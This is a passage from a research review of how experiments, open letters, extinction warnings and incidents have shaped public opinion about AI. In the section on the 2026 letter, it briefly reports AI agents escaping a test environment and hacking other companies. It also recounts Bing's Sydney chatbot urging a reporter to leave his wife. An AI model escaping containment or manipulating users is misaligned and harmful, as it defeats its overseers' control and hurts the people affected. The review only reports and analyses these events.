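| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 49% | +7.5 points |
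| The government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | −8.3 points |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | −10.2 points |
| AI, software or a robot will replace my job | 19% | −2.7 points (within chance) |
| I will lose my job because I lack technological skill | 9% | +0.2 points (within chance) |

In an experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, half an hour of tasks with ChatGPT made people noticeably less likely to call AI a threat to humanity. The margin of error is wide, and the true effect could be anywhere from about 4 to 16 points. The researchers had instead expected people who saw what ChatGPT could do at work to fear for their jobs and turn against the technology.

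The same people moved to the left on social policy. On a five-point scale, their support for government-provided training rose by 0.21, for guaranteed jobs by 0.14 and for the unemployed by 0.13, though chance could more easily explain the last two changes. On a scale from 0 (extremely left-wing) to 10 (extremely right-wing), the ChatGPT group placed themselves 0.33 points further left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected to benefit from AI but recognised that it could harm other workers.

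Participants' written answers support that explanation only weakly. When asked what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on work, the ChatGPT group wrote less than the control group about job losses, retraining and income support, and more about AI's limitations, but the differences were just over one percentage point of the text. They are consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that people had a more realistic view of chatbots after a single conversation. The analysis left out 37 answers from the ChatGPT group and one from the control group because ChatGPT had probably written them.

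Everyone in the sample already had a ChatGPT account, so the experiment did not test first contact with the chatbot. When YouGov looked for participants in the spring of 2023, only about 16% of the people it asked had an account. Two thirds of the final sample were men, and almost four fifths had a degree. Haslberger and colleagues argue that newcomers would react more strongly, so their estimates are probably too low. But people without accounts may have been warier of AI to begin with, as future non-users were in Denmark, and the same email task could give a wary person a worse opinion of it.

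The result also reflects the time of the study. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) cautions that few workplaces had adopted such tools in mid-2023, and that people may fear more for their own jobs as companies use AI more widely.

These experiments are consistent with the surveys in which the public became warier of AI after ChatGPT's launch. If trying ChatGPT lowers the share who see AI as a threat to humanity by 10 percentage points among those who try it, and a fifth of the population tries it, as in the Danish panel, the national figure falls by only 2 points. Bad news that reaches everyone can easily outweigh that. The effect of an hour with ChatGPT may also have disappeared by the following week.

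*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a June 2023 survey of 402 Americans, most of whom disagreed with the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world". Just before they answered, the researchers, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, had a random half of them talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes. If a conversation reduces fear, as it did for Schmidt's participants, the combined answers make Americans look a little calmer than they were.

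Neither the Schmidt nor the Haslberger experiment had a group that watched someone else use the chatbot. Participants who used it got hands-on access, saw what it could do and experienced its conversational manner. The results show the combined effect of all three, a combination that resembles ChatGPT's launch, but cannot show how much came from access alone.

### Describing AI in human terms

Critics have long argued that calling a program "smart", or writing that it "thinks", misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with 815 Americans. They took published articles about language models and recommendation systems (software that suggests films or products) and wrote two versions of each, one with human-like descriptions of AI and one without. For example, "nobody understands how language models 'think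 and make the decisions they do'" became "nobody understands the mechanisms behind them" in the second version. Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages in one version.

The questions covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people will lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society. For each of 13 outcomes, Hou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the observed answers are five times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it has an effect of plausible size.

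When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including the fear of losing control. It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. Human-like wording therefore had little or no immediate influence on how capable or dangerous AI seemed. A one-hour experiment cannot rule out a small effect that builds up over years of reading such language.

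Earlier work on trust found something similar. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) asked 954 people which of two fictitious AI products they would be more likely to trust. According to Hou and colleagues, human-like language made no overall difference, though it seemed to matter for some types of product when combined with particular kinds of wording.

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) found that wording affected trust, but the effects depended on the rest of the article. In the first experiment, 862 people in Germany read a news story about a medical chatbot. The story stressed either progress or risk, and it described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way. The table shows the combined estimated effects on trust, measured on a seven-point scale, relative to the risk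 story with neither description.

| | No description | Human-like description | Machine-like description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story stressing risk | 0 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Story stressing progress | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

Trust was fairly similar across five of the six versions and lower for the risk story without a description. Either kind of description seems to have reassured readers unsettled by the risk story, while readers of the hopeful story seem to have needed little reassurance. The machine-like description worked at least as well as the human-like one, and the effect of the human-like one was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. This is some evidence against the idea that people trust AI more because it sounds human.

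Descriptions can matter more when people go on to use the system. In an experiment reported by Scientific American in 2023, a team at the MIT Media Lab gave three groups the same chatbot but described it differently to each. People's ratings of the chatbot matched the description they were given. "A lot of this actually happens in our head," said Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers. So what people had read or heard about ChatGPT before using it may have affected their experience of it.

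### Making a chatbot more human-like

Changing the chatbot itself is a more direct test of whether a personified product has a special appeal. In the second German experiment, 868 people used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. Half used "Kai", which had a human picture and a warm style, and half used "InfoBot", which had a picture of a computer chip and gave concise, factual answers. People felt more of a relationship with Kai, by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. Trust, credibility, usefulness and willingness to use such a system did not differ significantly between the two groups. Silva Luna and colleagues measured fear before the conversation, so the experiment cannot show whether Kai seemed more or less dangerous than InfoBot.

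*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants talked in their own language for four or five minutes with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers independently varied the chatbot's appearance and style (including a human name and picture, informal language and irregular response times) and its sociability (warmth, empathy and follow-up questions).

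Participants rated the version with both features 0.39 points more human on a five-point scale than the version with neither. They did not rate it significantly more intelligent or competent. To measure trust through behaviour, the researchers let people entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot in a game with real rewards. People entrusted almost the same amount to both versions on average.

People did write more to the human-like version, by 0.25 standard deviations. If one picked a user of each version at random, the user of the human-like one would have written more about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the design had no effect. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe this measure as the number of messages in one place and as message length in another, so it is unclear whether people sent more messages or longer ones. The human-like chatbot also wrote more, which may have encouraged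 longer replies.

Reactions varied by country. Brazilians who used the most human-like version were more inclined to use such a system again and to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version that looked human but was not very sociable had the opposite effects and also lowered trust. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so these national differences are suggestive at best, but they make it risky to assume that one persona will attract people everywhere.

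#### No measure of attention

None of these experiments measured whether a human-like manner makes people notice AI or remember it later. The closest measure is how much people wrote, but the researchers had paid them to have the conversation. That measure doesn't show whether they would have opened the chatbot on their own, told a friend about it or read the next article about AI.

In the reading experiment, Hou and colleagues tested comprehension after each article and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine answers right. Based on the number of people they report starting and remaining in each group, 34 of the 400 people who read the human-like versions failed, compared with 48 of the 400 who read the plain versions. Human-like language may have made the texts slightly easier to follow or remember, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten,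 and the experiment was not designed to test recall.

These experiments also have a problem with what they count as human-like. In an earlier survey of 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked what had made a chatbot seem human or not. About a third mentioned how well the conversation flowed, a quarter whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and more than a fifth its speed. Hardly anyone brought up consciousness or a soul without prompting. Two thirds rated the chatbot at least somewhat human-like, even though it had been instructed not to pretend to be human.

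Much of what people call human-like is therefore the ability to hold a fluent conversation, which InfoBot could do as well as Kai. The experiments compare a chatbot that already seems fairly human with one that has a name, a picture and a friendlier tone. Their small effects suggest that these additions were not essential to ChatGPT's success, which is consistent with its launch without a face or voice, but they do not show that conversation itself was unimportant. A better test would have one group chat with a model and another use the older form of the same model, which continued a passage the user typed. That would repeat the accidental comparison between ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 in late 2022, but with random assignment.

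### Reading about a demonstration of ability

The story in the first German experiment described a demonstration of ability, reporting research in which a chatbot gave better answers to patients' questions than doctors did. All 862 participants read about this result, so the experiment cannot show how the demonstration itself affected them, only how their trust differed with the way the story presented it. Among participants given no description of the chatbot, trust was 0.43 points higher after the progress story than after the risk story.

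To test the effect of a demonstration of ability properly, researchers could show one group a film of AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol and another a film of equal length in which a human challenger beats him. Both groups would see an exciting match and a famous man lose, so any difference between the groups would come from the machine's ability. To measure attention, the researchers would need to ask participants a week later what they remembered, or record, with their permission, whether they had searched for AI.

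The ChatGPT tasks in the British experiment may be the closest substitute, because participants saw the system perform work they understood. They became more favourable to AI and no more worried about their jobs. But they also controlled the system and benefited from its help. Watching a machine defeat a national champion, as many South Koreans did in 2016, could easily make people feel differently.

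### Reading warnings of catastrophe

A text's claims about AI appear to matter more than whether it uses human-like language. Hou and colleagues gave a separate group of 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change).

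They also became less confident in safety testing, but that result is less certain. The questions about testing differed before and after the reading, and everyone received the two sets in the same order. If the second set led to more pessimistic answers, confidence would appear to fall whatever people had read. This doesn't affect the comparison of human-like and plain wording, since both groups answered the same two sets. The shift in views about AI's overall effect on society is more convincing because that question was the same both times.

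*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides much more evidence on warnings. It reports three experiments run between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. A control group read nothing, while the other groups read five headlines with short opening texts. Each group's headlines covered one subject: existential risk (the possibility of AI causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe), present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

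The researchers asked how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how readers of the existential-risk headlines differed from people who read nothing. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

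| Judgement | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause a catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI can cause a catastrophe (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI can cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI can cause present harms (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

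Reading five headlines made a catastrophe seem slightly more possible. A rise of 0.28 on the five-point scale is equivalent to 28 people in 100 moving up one step while the rest stay the same. Every group still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

Ratings of present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly, except in the second experiment, where readers of the existential-risk headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it would fit the idea that warnings of catastrophe make ordinary harms seem trivial. In the third experiment, which had more people, the difference was small and in the other direction. Its margin of error runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall as large as the earlier one unlikely. The second experiment's result was probably chance, though the two experiments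 differed somewhat in how many statements each person rated.

These questions measure beliefs about AI more than concern about it. A person can rate the impact of biased hiring software as very large without worrying much about it. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes the results as levels of worry, which goes slightly beyond the wording of the questions.

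Trying a chatbot and reading a warning therefore have opposite effects on opinion. Using ChatGPT made Britons less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity, while reading a few headlines made Americans think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the spring of 2023, many people did both in the same week. None of these experiments combined the two, so they cannot show which effect would be stronger, or whether people who had just seen a chatbot make a silly mistake would take a warning less seriously.

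### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test a common objection to warnings about extinction, that speculative disasters draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and fake pornography. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a prominent version, a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, which called for serious discussion of "actual risks" and said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Before ChatGPT became famous, specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already argued that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues. One pointed out that such stories are vivid and easy to tell, but that this does not make what they describe the greatest risk.

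The objection combines several claims about different kinds of attention. The simplest is that a person can only worry so much, so fear of extinction leaves less room for fear of biased software. The experiments are fairly good evidence against this claim. Concern for present harms did not reliably fall, and in the first experiment people who read about catastrophe also thought AI more capable of causing present harms. A warning about one danger may make AI seem more dangerous in general.

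Even for individuals, the main test doesn't measure which risks people would put first. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could call every one important, but someone with only one evening to give to a campaign has to choose. Ranking the risks would force a similar choice. Hoes and Gilardi included rankings in their first two experiments, but they based their main test of the objection on the separate ratings. The survey also listed present harms for everyone, so people who might have forgotten about biased software after reading about extinction were reminded of it. Of the five measures of attention, the experiments come closer to measuring concern than priority.

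Newsrooms' space for AI stories is more limited than readers' capacity for worry. An editor who has room for one AI story and chooses a scientist's warning of extinction has to leave out the story about a faulty benefits system, and readers can't worry about a story they never see. Experiments that show people headlines leave out this competition between stories. In the news counts, articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence stayed at 1.9% of AI coverage in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. That suggests the idea did not crowd out other AI stories in that period, though a single term is a crude measure of extinction warnings.

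Some critics worry more about governments than about the public. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a House of Lords committee that considered fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The article also argues that a focus on extinction serves wealthy countries and neglects people whom AI is already harming elsewhere. An opinion experiment cannot settle either complaint, because a minister can divert staff and money to extinction risks even if the public remains as worried about discrimination as before.

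In the university's account, Hoes rightly says only that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. A warning might lead a committee to spend less time on present harms, or it might lead a government to create a new committee with time for both kinds of danger. Ministers and officials make those choices under limits that survey participants do not face, so finding out which happened would require comparing agendas, budgets and laws before and after prominent warnings.

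## Open letters and expert warnings

An open letter doesn't demonstrate a new AI ability or give readers a human-like product to try. If letters can draw public attention to AI by themselves, it must be because of who signs them or how serious a danger they describe. The four best-known attempts were published between 2023 and 2026, when AI was already in the news.

### Two warnings in 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, dated its letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" 22 March 2023. Fortune (2023) reported a week later that the signatories wanted all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be verifiable, though they didn't explain how, and asked governments to impose one if the companies refused. The institute's *FAQs about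 FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarified that most AI research, and products already on the market, could continue. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so signatories, but no leading laboratory paused.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but made no specific demand. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics found it odd that the company heads had signed. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites Meredith Whittaker's objection that some of the people warning about AI had the power to pause it themselves.

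Google searches about existential risk from AI rose quickly that spring and fell back before the end of the year. In the data for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), however, searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Both descriptions can be right, because a rise that looks steep on its own Google Trends chart can look almost flat when plotted with a larger one. The letters probably led some people to look up the danger, but only for a few months.

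Extinction remained a minor topic in press coverage of AI. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) traces Swedish articles about AI, which multiplied from January 2023. Articles about short-term risks increased most, while those about long-term risks rose only modestly. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compares news about AI risks across six regions and finds the most emphasis on existential threats in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%.

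Polls from 2023 show that many Americans agreed with the warnings, but they do not show that the warnings persuaded them. In an August poll listed in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development down. *Measuring the Machine* cites a survey of 2,407 Americans by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 59% supported "the Pause letters". The paper treats the two texts as one, so it is hard to tell which one the figure refers to. Pollsters could not have measured support for either text before it existed, and many of the people polled may already have been wary of AI.

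### The superintelligence statement of 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and more drastic statement. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed again. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, also signed, so newspapers could cover the statement for a reason that had little to do with AI.

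The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), released the same month, reports that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies built it without proper safeguards. This is a single poll from the organisation that was asking for the ban, and it can't show what effect the statement had on opinion.

No published search or news series isolates the statement's effect either. The daily survey of Americans' support for AI development was running at the time, but it is too small to detect any but a very large reaction. It does show that support had been falling since the spring of 2025, so the statement cannot have started the decline.

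### "Pacing the Frontier"

The fourth text, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from employees of the leading AI companies. On 28 July 2026, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They warn that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

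On the first day, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count by company, with 546 signatories at Anthropic (about 10% of the staff listed on LinkedIn), 350 at OpenAI (3%) and 199 at Google and its laboratory DeepMind (2%). The signatories were therefore a small minority of the workforce, though an unusually senior one.

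Polls allow a rough before-and-after comparison for this letter. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans in a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll said AI was developing too fast. Another Economist/YouGov poll in early October also found 71%, according to Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026). The October figure covers only registered voters, and if both polls were about equally precise, they could have missed a real change of almost five points. Still, the share of people who thought AI was moving too fast did not visibly change, even though the letter, several security incidents and Amodei's own call for a slowdown in September all came between the two polls.

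The other polls that Hendrix collected show the risk of comparing answers to different questions. In mid-September, 55% of adults told CBS News and YouGov that AI companies should stop or slow down. About a week later, Quinnipiac University put the figure at 77%, but its question included the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated", and the CBS question did not. Using the two polls as a before and after would show a 22-point rise in a week, most of it probably caused by the wording.

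Another possible effect is a wider gap between the parties. In a Fox News poll from January, 64% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too quickly. In the October Economist/YouGov poll, the figures were 82% and 59%. Between the two polls, President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown and Democrats began attacking him for it. Here too, the polls asked different questions, so the wider gap is only weak evidence that the argument over pacing split opinion along party lines without much raising the overall share who thought AI was moving too quickly.

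### Whether the letters created attention

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eight days before the date on the pause letter. The number of headlines about AI and ChatGPT had already more than tripled between December and February. The letters cannot have caused that earlier rise, and a request to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" would probably have meant little to newspaper readers who had never heard of GPT.

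The letters could have given people who were already curious about chatbots something specific to worry about. In the terms of agenda-setting research, they would have changed which side of the issue came to mind more than how often people thought about it. The short-lived rise in searches about existential risk fits this explanation, but other events could also have contributed. On 29 March 2023 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine for shutting AI development down, and in early May Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers. GPT-4 itself may also have frightened some people. Monthly or quarterly data can't separate the effects of events that came so close together.

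The same problem arises with the 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier". A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter gave reporters a way to continue a story they were already covering.

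Two open letters from 2015 make a useful comparison because they came before both AlphaGo's match and ChatGPT. In January, the Future of Life Institute published a call for more research on making AI reliable and beneficial. Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and many AI researchers signed it. In July, researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control.

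The letters may well have increased newspaper coverage of AI, which more than doubled in 2015 in the sample of five American papers. Nobody has separated their effect from that of other AI events that year. The wider public reacted less, if at all. Searches for AI stayed low for most of the decade before ChatGPT, so the letters did not produce a lasting rise in searches.

The comparison with 2023 isn't quite fair, because a request for more research is much less alarming than a warning of extinction. Still, the earlier letters had famous signatories and a frightening subject, and they apparently did not lead the public to look up AI. Warnings seem to reach many more people when the public already has a product in mind.

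### Whether extinction displaced other concerns

Hoes and Gilardi found little sign in their experiments that warnings of extinction distract individuals from present harms, but they did not study governments, funders or campaigners. An analysis posted online in late 2023 looked for evidence of distraction in those groups. Its author worked in AI governance and acknowledged being closer to the side that worries about extinction.

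| Indicator | Finding | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Government policy | President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of four sessions on risks concerned catastrophic ones. | Nobody knows what either would have contained without the warnings. |
| Google searches | Interest in most critics of present harms, and in their organisations, held steady or grew. | Growing interest in AI could have lifted every topic at once. |
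| Twitter followers | These critics gained followers at least as fast as before. | People may have followed them for the quarrel about extinction. |
| Grants | In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, after $0.57 million over five years in 2021. | Funders take months to decide, and the data cover only two foundations. |
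| Environmental politics | Concern about climate change does not seem to have made countries forget air pollution. | Few environmentalists reject long-term risks the way many critics of AI do. |

The grant figures are more striking when measured per year, because the Algorithmic Justice League's annual funding from Ford nearly quadrupled. The policy evidence is mixed. The British organisers explained why an international summit should concentrate on dangers that cross borders, but the people who wanted to discuss biased software still got one session out of four.

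The author also used the search data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, controlling for general interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk led to an estimated fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright and an estimated rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The author names copyright as the only possible case of displacement, but searches for "AI ethics" also fell by 0.1, a small effect that is hard to attribute to chance.

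These estimates rest on the strong assumption that only general interest in AI drives both kinds of search. If a Senate hearing covered both extinction and copyright, searches for both would rise, and the method would wrongly count the added interest in copyright as an effect of the extinction warnings. The author accepted that the model was inaccurate and called the result weak evidence.

Together, the five indicators make a large displacement in 2023 unlikely, though they can't rule out a small one or one that took years to develop. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, later said he had been wrong. He noted that campaigners on the two sides had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

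### Which warnings move people to act

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction have won agreement without getting anyone to sign a petition or call a politician, and that campaigners should talk about nearer harms. They take extinction seriously themselves, so their complaint is about tactics. They also have a stake in the answer, since two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI. The other two work for the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that advises European policymakers.

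Trippenbach and colleagues offer a three-part explanation. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. They also engage poorly with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. All three ideas come from research on other subjects, and the researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

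The paper reports a message test from October 2025, in which 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four messages drawn at random from a set of 18, and people picked the ones most and least likely to make them act. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall, though they ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. In its summary of the paper, the Centre for Future Generations (*From catastrophic to concrete*) presents this result as validation of the argument.

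The test supports less than that, because a forced choice ranks messages against each other and doesn't measure how well any of them works. If 30 people in 100 would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 25 after reading about extinction, extinction could still rank last. Each theme also had only three messages, so one odd message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, which suggests that vagueness may put people off more than the scale of the disaster does.

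A British trial, as described in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, provides stronger evidence. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, jobs scored 58 and extinction 14. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one, so it is unclear which harm to choose when following the advice to campaign on "nearer harms".

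Other parts of the essay's case are weaker. It contrasts about 300 people at a London march against extinction risk with over 1,800 signatures on a Pennsylvania petition against a data centre, but signing a petition takes far less effort than marching. It also reports, citing the Seismic Foundation, that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, describe that concern as steady at around 60%.

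People who favor stating the catastrophic risk directly argue partly that honesty requires it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, objected that even "Pacing the Frontier" was too soft. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge was somewhat or very likely to collapse, he wrote, officials would close it at once, and nobody would begin a statement by praising the commutes it might offer. thezvi shares the worry but defends the vaguer wording as a concession needed to get so many senior people to sign. Earlier, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) described difficulty in talking about existential risk as a danger in its own right, because institutions can't deal with a threat that people struggle to discuss.

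There is also some evidence that direct warnings persuade people who listen to them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) follows 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply refuse to consider warnings of mass death. But the attendees had chosen to be there, and raising their estimates that night didn't commit them to doing anything. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, 79% of participants reported more concern after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, though people asked whether their concern has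 increased may say yes to be agreeable.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether action on nearer harms would also reduce the larger danger. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and children will lead to safety testing, audits and liability rules that also apply to the most powerful systems. They admit that the anger could instead lead only to age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

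The two sides may also be thinking of different audiences. ControlAI, a campaign group with a team of three, used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, without needing a mass movement. "Pacing the Frontier" was also a request to a government.

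## Incidents and scandals

Incidents are failures or injuries that have already happened, whereas the open letters warned mostly of future harm. This makes incidents AI's closest equivalent to the oil spills and nuclear accidents that Birkland studied. If people respond most to a human-like manner, a chatbot that writes something disturbing should draw more attention than a less human-like system that does far more harm.

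### Human-like products that misbehaved

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016, eight days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol. Users soon got it to post racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft removed it within 24 hours, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of news reports about AI failures. *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Scherer, 2016) called its rise and fall "by far the most entertaining AI news of the past week". Any effect Tay had on attention to AI in general is hard to find in monthly or yearly records, because the Go match took place in the same month.

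In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Google denied it, put Lemoine on leave and later dismissed him. Lookups of "sentient" in the Merriam-Webster dictionary rose 480% that month, according to the publisher's *Word of the Year 2022* (2022). The publisher gives only the percentage, so the number of extra lookups is unknown.

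The LaMDA story had a persona and a human drama, but the public could not try the system. The story doesn't seem to have drawn wider interest to AI as a subject, since AI hashtags and Google searches for AI began to climb only after ChatGPT's release.

In February 2023, early users reported threats and declarations of love from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. On 16 February, The New York Times published a long conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name, and urged a reporter to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. The reports about Sydney may explain part of the spike in coverage that Xian and colleagues found that month, which might otherwise be attributed to competition between Google and Microsoft. They fit the timing slightly better than the two companies' chatbot announcements, which came the week before the spike began.

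From 2024, American families sued chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes news stories about people who had confided in chatbots, often over thousands of messages, before taking their own lives. The families allege that the products lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to mental health problems. How far the chatbots contributed to the deaths is disputed.

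News of such cases coincided with the rise in searches for "AI regulation" in August 2025, which the open letters of 2023 had not produced. The first widely reported lawsuit, in October 2024, also involved a human-like product and the death of a child, but no similar rise followed. One possible reason is that the 2024 case concerned Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, while the best-known case of August 2025 concerned ChatGPT, which far more adults had used.

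### Harm from systems without a persona

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody doubted that the car had been driving itself, but people could argue about blame because a human safety driver was at the wheel. Uber suspended its tests. Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* calls Herzberg's death the first known case of a driverless vehicle killing a pedestrian on a public road.

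Pollsters had already been asking Americans about such cars, which makes this the best-measured incident of all.

| Question | Before the death | After the death |
|---|---|---|
| Too afraid to ride in a self-driving car (American Automobile Association, drivers) | 63% in December 2017 | 73% in April 2018 |
| Share who think driverless cars safer than human drivers, minus share who think them less safe (Morning Consult) | −3 points in January 2018 | −23 points in spring 2018 |
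| Likely to ride in one (Northeastern University and Gallup, then the Brookings Institution) | 25% in autumn 2017 | 21% in 2018 |

The Morning Consult result is the strongest. Each poll had roughly 2,200 respondents, so chance would seldom produce a swing of more than about 5 points, and this one was 20. The result in the last row is much weaker because the organisations used different methods. IndustryWeek's *Driverless Cars?* (2018), which makes the comparison, describes the earlier survey as postal and the later one as a survey of internet users.

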